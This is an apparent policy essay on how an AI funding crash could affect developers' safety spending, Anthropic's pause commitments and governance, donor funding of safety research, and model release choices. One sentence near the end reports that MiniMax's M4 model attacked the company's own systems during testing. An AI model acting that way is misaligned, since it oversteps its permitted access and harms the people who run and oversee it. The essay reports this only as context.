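Developers rarely publish a total for safety spending, so any comparison has to rely on assumptions. Take a developer with the same revenue as Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, about $185 million a day. Suppose it employs 200 people to test models, each costing $1 million a year including shares, and their tests use $100 million of computing. Running its models for customers takes 40% of revenue, and filters make up 5% of that cost. It releases four important models a year, tests each for two weeks after finishing it, and gains 10% more sales from each release.

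| Safety cost | Yearly amount | Share of revenue | If revenue fell by a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and red-teaming | $0.3 billion | 0.4% | $0.3 billion |
| Filters | $1.4 billion | 2% | $0.9 billion |
| Two weeks' delay for each model | $0.6 billion | 0.9% | $0.4 billion |

The cost of delay is the missing sales minus what the developer would have spent on serving those customers.

This developer would probably shorten the delay first. That brings in money almost immediately, requires no layoffs, and is hard for outsiders to detect. The table may understate the temptation in a crash, because a developer that is losing customers needs its next model urgently. If that model would raise sales by 30% instead of 10%, each week of testing costs three times as much in lost sales.

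Filters are the largest item in the table, but removing them would be riskier for the company. Users would soon get dangerous answers, and some would publish them. The company would be more likely to switch to cheaper filters. If these worked equally well and added only 1% to running costs, the yearly filter bill would fall from $1.4 billion to about $270 million with no loss of safety. Financial pressure could be useful because it would give engineers a strong reason to make filters more efficient.

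Laying off every tester would save this developer less than half a percent of its revenue. For a developer with $1 billion in annual revenue, the same tests would cost 30% of revenue. Small developers would therefore have much more reason to cut evaluations, which fits the pattern Rose found among airlines.

Contracts limit what a developer can cut. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's purchase commitments falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter pace. Anthropic has enough cash to pay, but a developer without such savings would have to cut spending it had not committed to, including staff and research. Long-term safety research would be especially exposed because no product release has to wait for it.

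### Anthropic's promise to pause

Developers write safety frameworks partly to stop themselves from making such cuts. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It called for stronger safeguards as models gained more dangerous abilities. If a model became dangerous before the safeguards were ready, the policy implied that Anthropic would temporarily stop training more powerful ones. But it let Anthropic change its commitments if other developers would not make similar ones.

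*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* describes how Anthropic loosened its policy. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced some numerical limits with more general descriptions, and SaferAI lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9. On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 replaced the commitment to pause with regular risk reports, outside review in some cases, and a list of safety goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but nonbinding. It also turned some safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

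Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it made no sense to keep such promises alone while competitors raced ahead. In its new policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer stops alone, those with the weakest protections will take the lead. GovAI, an AI governance research group, largely agreed. It pointed out that Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in use, and that an honest policy is better than a promise nobody expects the company to keep. But it warned that developers who had copied the original policy might now drop their own commitments.

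*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that investors' expectations, as well as competitors, led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause. Anthropic raised $30 billion that month, and a pause would have interrupted the growth that investors were paying for. The essay also notes that Anthropic's valuation was higher each time it loosened the policy. This proves little, because the valuation kept rising and almost any decision would fit the pattern. It is more concerning that Anthropic dropped the promise when it had no trouble raising money, because a developer running out of cash would find a pause even harder to afford.

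If competition was the main obstacle to pausing, a severe crash might remove it. Anthropic could then pause with less fear of falling behind, but its policy would no longer commit it to do so. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a critical reading of the company's filing for investors, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also reports that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. A company with that plan would be reluctant to pause even after several competitors had failed.

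Other developers' policies contain similar exceptions. OpenAI's framework, revised in April 2025, lets the company relax its requirements under certain conditions if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A developer short of money that released such a model could therefore give financially healthier ones a reason to lower their standards. Legal duties are harder to drop, and Anthropic now keeps a separate compliance framework for them.

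### Company structures that are supposed to protect safety

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to consider more than profit. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they must balance shareholders' financial interests with those of people the company affects and with the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

Being a public benefit corporation could matter if a struggling developer received a takeover offer. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter, whose directors could hardly refuse such a high price even if they thought Musk was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation would have more freedom to refuse a buyer with a poor safety record.

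The law lets directors decide how much weight to give each interest, and in Delaware, where Anthropic is registered, only shareholders can sue over the balance. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy specialist at Cornell University, told ABC News that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors could value the shares less because of the public benefit structure, which might make it slightly harder to raise money.

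On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei said the company had been obsessed with safety from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The company's main protection for that priority is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Zinner reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three, and a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of that vote. Amazon and Google hold large stakes but cannot vote on most matters. Public shareholders therefore could not replace the board if they thought safety testing was costing them too much.

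The trust is less powerful than this suggests. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of its four board seats was vacant in early October 2026. That left three directors on each side, and Amodei had the deciding vote in a tie. The trust agreement was not public, so outsiders could not check how the trust could be dissolved. Mowshowitz concludes from the company's filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The scaling policy now lets the trust demand outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers, but these powers mainly concern existing models and do not let the trust veto the next training run.

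Employees could decide the outcome in a crash. Many Anthropic employees joined because of its concern for safety, but they also own shares and might oppose a pause that could bankrupt the company. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Employees had been about to sell some of their shares at a valuation of $86 billion, but money was probably only part of the reason. They may also have thought the board was wrong, since it never fully explained its decision.

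#### OpenAI and Google

Investors have also pressed OpenAI to change its structure. When SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in March 2025, it reserved the right to put in much less if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI became a public benefit corporation that October. But the attorneys general of California and Delaware had insisted that its nonprofit foundation stay in control, so the foundation can still appoint and remove the company's directors.

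A committee of the foundation can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits. This duty is stricter on paper than Anthropic's duty to balance several interests. But most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and they would know that stopping a model could leave OpenAI unable to pay for its computing. OpenAI depends more on new investment than Anthropic does, so a future investor could ask for weaker rules in return for rescuing the company. The attorneys general could object again, but they might hesitate if the alternative was bankruptcy.

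Google has no comparable structure. Its parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary corporation, and the motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus was not legally binding. Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, spent years asking for a more independent legal status before Google ended the talks in 2021. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control just over half of Alphabet's votes, so other shareholders could not force them to cut safety work to save money, or to keep it. Google's advertising income would give it less reason than other developers to make such cuts, but its safety teams would depend on the founders and managers continuing to think them worthwhile.

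## Who would pay for independent safety research

Researchers at universities and nonprofits could take over some of the safety work that developers drop in a crash, but most depend on grants. Much of the grant money comes from people who made their fortunes in technology, and some of that money is still invested in shares of AI developers. A crash could therefore reduce independent safety research at the same time as developers cut their own.

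### Where the money comes from

An informal estimate from public information puts donations to AI safety nonprofits at about $1.6 billion in 2026. Around $1.2 billion of that comes from Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025). It mainly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and has directed more than $8 billion to all its causes since 2014 (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Its grants for technical safety research rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. The 2026 estimate presumably also covers policy work and training for new researchers.

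Other donors give much less. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Several advisory groups, such as Longview Philanthropy, help rich people choose what to support.

Governments pay for some research too. The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control, and offered up to £1 million per project. By early 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The whole fund is only about 2% of what donors give in a year, and the projects will take more than a year to spend it.

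| Source | Where its money comes from | Amount | Exposure to a crash in AI shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mostly a Facebook fortune | About $1.2 billion for AI safety in 2026 | High |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Mostly Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic | About $34 million in 2025 | High |
| OpenAI Foundation | About a quarter of OpenAI's shares | $25 billion pledged for health and "AI resilience" | Very high |
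| Anthropic's founders and staff | Anthropic shares | More than $130 billion pledged to all causes | Very high |
| Alignment Project | The UK government, companies and foundations | £27 million | Fairly low |
| Developers' own grants | Company budgets | Often $10 million or less per programme | High |

The OpenAI Foundation could become the largest of these funders. Its shares in OpenAI are worth roughly $300 billion at the company's latest valuation of $1.25 trillion, but it cannot easily sell them while OpenAI is private. The foundation has not said how much of its $25 billion pledge will go to safety research.

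### The argument that donors would lose money together

In 2024 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, warned that a crash in AI shares would cut safety grants. He pointed out that Nvidia's shares had fallen by half or more in 2018, 2020 and 2022, and that option prices implied about a 15% chance of such a fall in any one year. If that chance stayed the same, at least one such fall in five years would be slightly more likely than not.

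Todd thought a crash might halve the capital of the donors who fund safety research, and that safety groups should plan for this. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation still seemed to own shares in Meta, and other donors had stakes in Anthropic. The donors' other investments would probably fall too, because investors who are frightened about AI tend to sell other risky assets. A crash could also make people who had warned about AI look foolish, which would make it harder to find new donors.

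Relying on one funder makes this worse. In early 2025 Todd estimated that more than half of all donations for AI safety came from Moskovitz and Tuna, and that many groups got about 80% of their budget from them. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, has supported much of the work on AI safety. A nonprofit director whom Pollard interviewed says effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. But if the estimate for 2026 is right, AI safety still relies on Coefficient Giving for about three quarters of its money.

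The autumn of 2026 was a partial test of Todd's argument. Nvidia's shares lost almost half their value between October and late November, but Anthropic still sold its shares for more than it had first asked. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that on 23 November the Nasdaq rose about 6% while Anthropic's shares fell 1.4%. AI shares therefore do not always move together, and a donor who owns several has some protection against trouble at one company. That protection would be much weaker in a severe crash, when all the large developers would be cutting back.

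### What Anthropic's founders and staff have promised

All seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. In October 2026 the pledge was worth nearly $80 billion at the latest private price, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). At the $83 price of the November share sale, it was worth $112 billion. Its value grew only because the share price rose, and could shrink just as quickly if the price fell.

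Anthropic's filing for investors calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided how much they will give, when, or to whom.

The founders have very little of this money in cash. Each sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering for about $280 million, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). Anthropic reported that existing shareholders sold 23,648,646 shares in total, exactly seven times as many, so it seems no employee or early investor sold any. Together the seven founders received almost $2 billion, or about 1.4% of the value of their holdings. Even so, 80% of that cash would be nearly $1.6 billion before tax, enough to match a year of donations to AI safety.

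The founders can sell some of the rest after about 180 days and possibly all of it once Anthropic reports its third-quarter 2027 results, but they may have to wait until 18 November 2027. Most other shareholders can sell by 17 May 2027 at the latest. If the shares crashed before then, employees could not sell. By 24 November the price had fallen to $81.91, slightly less than buyers in the offering had paid.

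Canelakes reports that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme. The company adds three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each share pledged by newer employees. At $95 a share, employees' pledges were worth about $23 billion and the company would add about $53 billion. Weinberg points out in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that shareholders bear the cost of the matching. They might therefore press Anthropic to make it less generous for new staff after a crash.

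Much of this money may reach charities slowly. Employees can put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account that holds money for charity until the donor decides where to send it. US law sets no deadline for paying the money out. If the fund keeps the shares instead of selling them, a crash would reduce the amount charities receive.

Anthropic has put 5% of its shares, worth about $70 billion at $83 each, into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests that the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or directly pay particular groups, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. The company says it keeps its safety research in-house because the research also has commercial value, so the fund may do little for outside safety researchers.

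A small part of the founders' pledge could sustain safety research through a crash. If the shares fell by 80% from the offering price, the pledge would still be worth about $22 billion, or 14 years of donations to AI safety at the 2026 rate. But many of the donors care about other causes, such as global health and animal welfare. They may also hesitate to sell after a crash, especially if they expect the price to recover.

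### What happened after FTX collapsed

The closest precedent is the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the largest donors to effective altruism and later went to prison for fraud. The FTX Future Fund began work in February 2022, hoping to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes. On 10 November its staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised.

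Groups that had already received money from FTX could also lose it. US bankruptcy law often lets a failed company recover gifts it made in the two years before bankruptcy if it was insolvent at the time, and state laws can cover earlier gifts. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist projects, agreed to repay all $26.8 million that FTX and its foundation had given it in 2022. It later decided to split up, and its projects became independent or moved to other organizations. The Alignment Research Center, a safety research nonprofit, chose to return a $1.25 million grant. FTX's lawyers also demanded records from the Center for AI Safety, which had received $6.5 million.

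People who had left other jobs to work on safety were now competing for much less money. Open Philanthropy invited applications from groups that had lost FTX grants, but it also paused most new commitments in this area and then raised its standards for grants. It had less to give because Meta's shares lost about 64% of their value in 2022. The field's two largest donors had made their money in different industries, but both became poorer in the same year. Todd later warned that something similar could happen again.

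Grants for safety research recovered within about three years of FTX's bankruptcy, but an AI boom helped them recover, and an AI crash would provide no such help. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, and the boom that followed brought new donors and made existing ones richer. It also benefited FTX's creditors, because the exchange had bought about $500 million of Anthropic shares, which its administrators sold in 2024 for about $1.3 billion.

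In Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Jeff Kaufman, who runs a biosecurity project, argues that charities would not have to return donations from Anthropic employees even if the whole industry collapsed. The money would come from shares that the employees earned lawfully and would belong to them, so Anthropic's creditors would normally have no claim on it. In that respect it is safer than FTX's money. Gifts from the company itself could be less secure if it made them while insolvent, but Anthropic is nowhere near insolvent.

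This protects only money that a charity has already received. If a group hired staff because it expected a large donation, and the donation never came, it would be in as much trouble as the groups that were waiting for FTX grants, even though nobody had committed fraud.

### How long a research group could last

Suppose a safety research group spends $5 million a year, all from donors who keep 70% of their wealth in AI shares. Those shares then fall by 80%, a little more than the Nasdaq fell in the dot-com crash. For each $100 the donors had, the $70 in AI shares is now worth $14 and the other $30 is unchanged. That leaves $44, a loss of 56%.

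If the donors keep giving the same share of their wealth, the group receives $2.2 million a year and has to find another $2.8 million. If their other investments also fell by a third, the donors would have $34 of each $100 left, and the group would have to find $3.3 million a year. The donors might also stop giving until they know how much they have lost.

| Reserves before the crash | Donations fall 56% | Donations fall 66% | Donations stop |
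|---|---|---|---|
| One year of spending, in cash | 1.8 years | 1.5 years | 1 year |
| Three years of spending, in cash | 5.4 years | 4.5 years | 3 years |
| Three years of spending, in AI shares | 1.1 years | 0.9 years | 0.6 years |

The table shows how long the group could continue without cuts. A group with three years of reserves in AI shares runs out of money sooner than one with a single year in cash. A group could easily end up holding its reserves in AI shares by accident if a donor gives it shares and it waits for a better price before selling them.

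If donations fell by 56% and the group had one year of cash, it could make its savings last five years by cutting its spending to $3.2 million. It would lose about a third of its work but could keep its best researchers. With three years of cash, it could survive the five years without cuts. Few groups have that much, partly because donors often prefer charities that urgently need money.

A large donor can provide the same protection by paying for several years in advance. This costs the donor little if the money would have gone to the group anyway, but the donor can no longer redirect it. That matters because a promising research plan in this field can look outdated a year later.

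### Whether donors should keep their AI shares

Some donors hold AI shares as part of a strategy called mission hedging. If AI advances quickly, the dangers become more urgent and the shares should rise, so the donors have more to spend when it is most needed. If AI stalls, they lose money but have less reason to spend it. Employees who kept their shares have also done well so far. In early 2026, when Anthropic was valued at $380 billion, it let staff sell up to $6 billion of shares, and buyers reportedly struggled to find sellers. The company's value has since risen to about four times that level.

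Mission hedging works much better for one donor than for a whole field. Imagine that AI shares either triple or fall by 80%, with equal chances, while cash keeps its value. Suppose also that safety research is twice as urgent in a boom, and that an extra dollar does less good when other donors are already giving more:

good done by an extra dollar = urgency / total funding from other donors

Urgency is 2 in a boom and 1 in a crash. Total funding starts at 1. If the other donors hold AI shares, it rises to 3 in a boom and falls to 0.2 in a crash.

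| Where a donor keeps $1 | Where other donors keep their money | Good done in a boom | Good done in a crash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI shares | Cash | 6 | 0.2 | 3.1 |
| Cash | Cash | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| AI shares | AI shares | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Cash | AI shares | 0.7 | 5 | 2.8 |

The assumptions favour AI shares, which gain 60% on average. A donor should buy them if the other donors hold cash, but if the others hold AI shares, the donor does almost twice as much good by holding cash. Most large AI safety donors are now in that situation. The next donor who is free to sell should probably sell at least enough shares to cover several years of grants.

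Holding AI shares also creates a conflict of interest. A donor who grows richer when Anthropic does well may be reluctant to support strict regulation or a pause in development. The head of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund it in order to serve Anthropic's interests. Transformer, which reported the accusation, gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving. A refusal alone is weak evidence of that motive, because a funder may also reject a campaign it considers ineffective.

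Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not personally profit from it. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the nonprofit will still have more to give away if Anthropic prospers. Selling the shares and buying a broad mix of investments would reduce the remaining conflict.

Some groups turn down money to protect their independence. METR does not accept donations from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. This policy makes its findings more credible but also means METR cannot rely on some of the largest new fortunes to get through a crash.

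### Whether less money would matter less

Todd's one consolation was that a crash would probably slow AI progress and leave more time for safety research. The research group in the example can be used to work out when that extra time would be enough. If AI can now do one-day tasks and its time horizon doubles every four months, it will reach one-month tasks in about 18 months. The group can spend $7.5 million by then if it keeps its full budget.

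In a mild crash, the group would still have only 18 months, and with 44% of its budget it could spend $3.3 million in that time. If compute growth halved, it would have 35 months and could spend $6.4 million, still less than it could without a crash. It could exceed that amount only if spending on computing froze, which would give it 62 months and let it spend about $11.4 million.

A severe crash would at least slow AI development when donors lost money, but in a mild crash donors would lose money and AI development would hardly slow. A moderate crash would be nearly as bad as a mild one, because Google and other rich developers would keep going at close to their old pace. Even in a severe crash, AI development may slow less than estimated, since AI systems that take over more of the research could speed up progress without more chips.

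Funding is not always as useful when it is spread over a longer period. A team that breaks up in the first year cannot use the extra time, and new researchers need years of training. But some safety research has to wait for more capable models, and a slower pace of development would give researchers longer to study each one.

### What cheaper researchers and chips could add

After a crash, each grant might pay for more research. Developers that ran short of money would probably lay off skilled researchers, and the shares that make jobs at AI companies attractive would be worth much less. A nonprofit could then hire people it could not have afforded in 2026. Some of them would know how frontier models are trained and tested, which outsiders often struggle to learn.

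Suppose the group in the example spends half its budget on pay, a quarter on computing and a quarter on everything else. If salaries fell by 20% and chip rents halved, the same work would cost 22.5% less. The group's remaining $2.2 million would then buy as much as $2.8 million did before the crash, so it could do 57% of its old work instead of 44%. Prices would have to fall by 56% overall to make up for the lost donations.

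The price of renting computing power might take a while to fall after a crash, because tight credit can make chips scarcer at first. A research group with little in reserve could run out of money before prices fell, while one with three years of cash could wait and then rent far more.

Funders also need people to judge proposals. In late 2025 Coefficient Giving's technical safety team had only three staff who investigated grants, and it said it often lacked the time to give more. A shortage of reviewers in good years leaves some money unspent, which could help fund research after a crash if the funder has kept it out of AI shares. But laid-off researchers would submit many more proposals, so a funder that dismissed its own reviewers to save money could miss the best chance in years to hire experienced people.

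## Whether developers would publish or withhold their models

A developer short of money could publish its models to win users, or keep them secret to sell them. Recent cases suggest that most developers would charge for their best model and publish older ones, often under licences that require large companies to pay. If a developer went bankrupt, a court would probably sell its models to the highest bidder, who would have few legal duties to keep the seller's safety promises.

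### Who published what in late 2026

| Who can use the model | Examples in late 2026 | What the developer can do after release |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | New models during testing | Change or delete the model |
| Selected organisations | Anthropic's Mythos | Choose the users, watch what they do, withdraw the model |
| The public, through an app or a paid service | The best public models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Filter requests, block users, correct or withdraw the model |
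| Anyone who downloads the weights | Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3.8, Meta's Muse Spark Open, Mistral's Large 4 | Publish a better version, but not recall the old one |

The best open models were not far behind the best closed ones. When Moonshot published its open model K3 in July 2026, K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Moonshot charged a third as much for K3 as Anthropic charged for its model.

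Open-weight models are free to download, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that the most capable ones can need millions of dollars of hardware to work at full capacity. Many people therefore use open models through cloud companies, which compete to run them cheaply.

### Why a struggling company might publish

In January 1998 Netscape announced it would publish the source code of its web browser. Microsoft was giving away a rival browser, so Netscape could no longer charge for its own and had just lost $88 million in a quarter. It hoped outside programmers would improve the browser for free, and that a popular browser would help it sell its server software.

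This did not save Netscape, which agreed ten months later to sell itself to the internet provider AOL. Few outsiders joined the open-source project, Mozilla, at first. Jamie Zawinski, one of its founders, resigned in 1999 and wrote that it had about 100 full-time Netscape programmers and about 30 part-time volunteers. The team rewrote much of the code and did not finish version 1.0 until June 2002. A year later AOL closed its browser division and gave $2 million to a new nonprofit, the Mozilla Foundation. The foundation released Firefox in 2004, and by the end of the decade at least a quarter of web users had it.

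Publishing the code kept Netscape's browser in development, but AOL had to pay programmers for years before the project succeeded. An AI model would be outdated by then, since few people today would want a language model from 2021. And if a developer published its model and then closed, nobody would be left to pay for the next one.

What happened to Blender, a 3D animation program, is closer to a bankruptcy. Investors shut down the Dutch company behind it in early 2002 but still owned the code. The founder, Ton Roosendaal, persuaded them to sell the code for €100,000. Users raised the money in seven weeks, and a new foundation published the code that October. Blender is still in use, and a film made with it, *Flow*, won an Oscar in 2025.

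Blender's users could afford the code because no company was offering much more for it. Users might buy an outdated or specialised AI model in the same way, but Google or Microsoft could easily outbid them for a model near the frontier.

### Why it might withhold

A closed model may be the only thing a failing developer still has to sell. Suppose a new model earns $100 million a year after running costs, and that this profit halves every six months as better models appear. The profit still to come, in millions of dollars, is

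100 × 0.5 / ln 2 ≈ 72

If the developer published the weights, other companies could run the model and push its price down towards the running costs, and the developer would lose most of that $72 million. After a year it would have only $18 million left to lose, and the publicity from publishing might be worth more. This helps explain why companies often publish a model only once they have a better one.

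In a severe crash, better models would appear more slowly. If the profit halved every two years instead, a new model would have $289 million in profit left to earn, and a year-old model would have $204 million. Developers would then have more reason to keep even their older models closed.

#### Stability AI

Stability AI, a London company, published the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022 and raised $101 million two months later. Giving away the model's weights attracted users and investors but did not bring in enough income. The company reportedly expected about $11 million of revenue in 2023 and about $153 million of costs, mostly for computing. In December 2023 it began charging companies for commercial use of its newer models.

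Stability AI's chief executive left in March 2024, and that June new investors put in about $80 million while suppliers reportedly forgave about $100 million of debt. Users complained about the licence for its next model, so the company made the model free for anyone with annual revenue below $1 million. Stability AI kept publishing weights while close to failure, but it tried to make larger users pay for them. It may have had little choice, because people had heard of it mainly through its free image models.

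#### Meta

Meta had plenty of money when it moved away from open release. It had published its Llama models since 2023, but Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) reported that Mark Zuckerberg was shifting the company towards an AI model that customers would pay for.

By August 2026 Meta had partly changed its mind and promised to publish Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Nolan (2026) suggests in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Meta wanted to regain momentum after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and that American open models needed to compete with Chinese ones.

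Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October under a licence with limited commercial terms, which lets many developers use the model for free, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). By then Meta had a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed. In *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Kitson (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, gave security and performance as the reasons. The timing also fits a simpler commercial explanation, that Meta gave away a model once it had a better one to keep.

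After a moderate crash, Meta would be well placed to use open weights against weaker rivals. Its advertising revenue could pay for training, and a good free model would lower the prices that OpenAI and Anthropic could charge.

### Why Chinese developers publish, and whether they will stop

Chinese developers publish more of their best models than American developers do, largely for business reasons. Webster points out that publicity helps start-ups find investors and staff. Start-ups also have too few chips to serve many users while training their next model, but other companies can run an open model on their own chips. Open release and low prices also attract programmers. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that they had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026.

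Giving a model away is easier when it was cheap to train. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) cites DeepSeek's figure of $294,000 for its R1 model, which covers only the last stage of training. Training the base model that R1 was built on had cost several million dollars more.

In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* argued that this period was ending because the companies needed income. Alibaba and Z.ai had just launched important models without publishing the weights, and Chinese developers had raised far less from investors than American ones. But *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* (Lv 2026) reported that Alibaba published the weights of its flagship Qwen3.8 on 13 August, the same day DeepSeek launched the official version of V4 Pro. The companies did need money, as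 ChinaTalk said, but several found a way to ask for it without closing their models.

Some developers of open models have changed their licences to limit free use. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026) ("Open-source models no longer want everyone to use them free") explains the terms for Moonshot's K3. A company that sells access to the model must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any twelve months. The limit counts all their revenue, so a cloud company with billions in sales would need an agreement however little it earned from K3, while a start-up that earned $19 million entirely from K3 would not. Companies can use the model internally for free.

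The income from these licences was still small. Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they earned from K3, but the talks were at an early stage, according to Global Times' *US cloud giants in talks to host China’s Kimi K3* (2026). DeepSeek instead kept a licence that lets anyone use V4 Pro commercially for free, but raised the peak-hour price of its own service by 350%, Huxiu reports.

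The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* predicts a mix of open and closed models, which is what happened during 2026. A crash would probably push large cloud companies such as Alibaba towards closed models, because they have the servers to sell access themselves. Start-ups with few chips would have more reason to keep publishing their models, as long as somebody still funded their training.

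#### Government control

Beijing could also stop publication for security reasons. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had discussed limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps and paid services, but the government wants more oversight of transfers of the models themselves overseas. By then, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

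Webster expects officials to block releases only if they see security risks that they cannot reduce and that outweigh the economic benefits. A Western crash could increase those benefits, because more foreign companies would want cheap models.

#### DeepSeek's safety conditions

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy on when it will release weights. It compares each new model with existing ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes what happens next:

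- If the model is weaker than the best existing open model, DeepSeek can publish it after standard checks.
- If it matches or beats the best open model but not the leading closed ones, DeepSeek must reduce the risks, consider releasing it in phases and get approval from its ethics committee.
- If it matches the leading closed models, DeepSeek must also document that it is safely below the company's red lines.

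Before publishing any model, DeepSeek will test it without the filters that protect its online service, since people who download the weights do not get those filters. This rule is sensible and goes further than most volunteer projects do. But the policy relies on expert judgement instead of fixed limits, and the committee consists mainly of DeepSeek's own managers and staff, whose judgement could be influenced if the company badly needed a successful release. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, Liu (2026) doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with business.

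A crash could also change which of DeepSeek's models need extra checks. If other developers stopped improving their models, more of DeepSeek's would match the best open or closed ones and face stricter conditions. But if a desperate rival published a dangerous model, DeepSeek could release a slightly weaker one after standard checks.

MiniMax has also begun to restrict what it releases. In tests, its new M4 model attacked the company's own computer systems. MiniMax restricted some abilities in the public version and will offer them only to a few approved Chinese research institutions, according to Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*.

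Safety concerns can delay a model even before training. Liu reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards. Anthropic had the money to wait because its record share sale took place in the same season.

### What would happen to a model in bankruptcy

Many struggling developers would make a deal before they reached bankruptcy court. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for the right to use its models. Inflection survived as a much smaller company and kept its model weights, but many of the people who understood them had left.

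No frontier developer has gone through bankruptcy, so US courts have rarely had to decide how to treat model weights. Bankruptcies of other kinds of companies have made some of the rules clear, but others are untested.

#### Who owns the weights

A developer normally controls the weights it trained, even if they are stored on rented servers. Lenders may have a claim on the weights as security for a loan. If lenders took over only a cluster of chips, they would get its disks but not automatically the right to use the models stored on them.

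It is less clear what kind of property weights are. US copyright law requires a human author, and a training program sets the weights automatically, so copyright may not protect them, though this is untested. Trade secret law is a safer way to protect closed models, but it applies only while the weights stay secret, so a leak could destroy much of the value of what the creditors hoped to sell.

Some customers could keep using a model after its developer failed. US bankruptcy law lets companies that license patents, copyrights or trade secrets from a bankrupt owner keep those rights, even if the owner abandons the contract. Microsoft, for example, has a licence to OpenAI's models until 2032. If OpenAI went bankrupt, Microsoft could probably keep using the models covered by the licence, but it could not force OpenAI to train new ones. Courts have not tested whether this rule covers model weights.

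#### How a court would sell them

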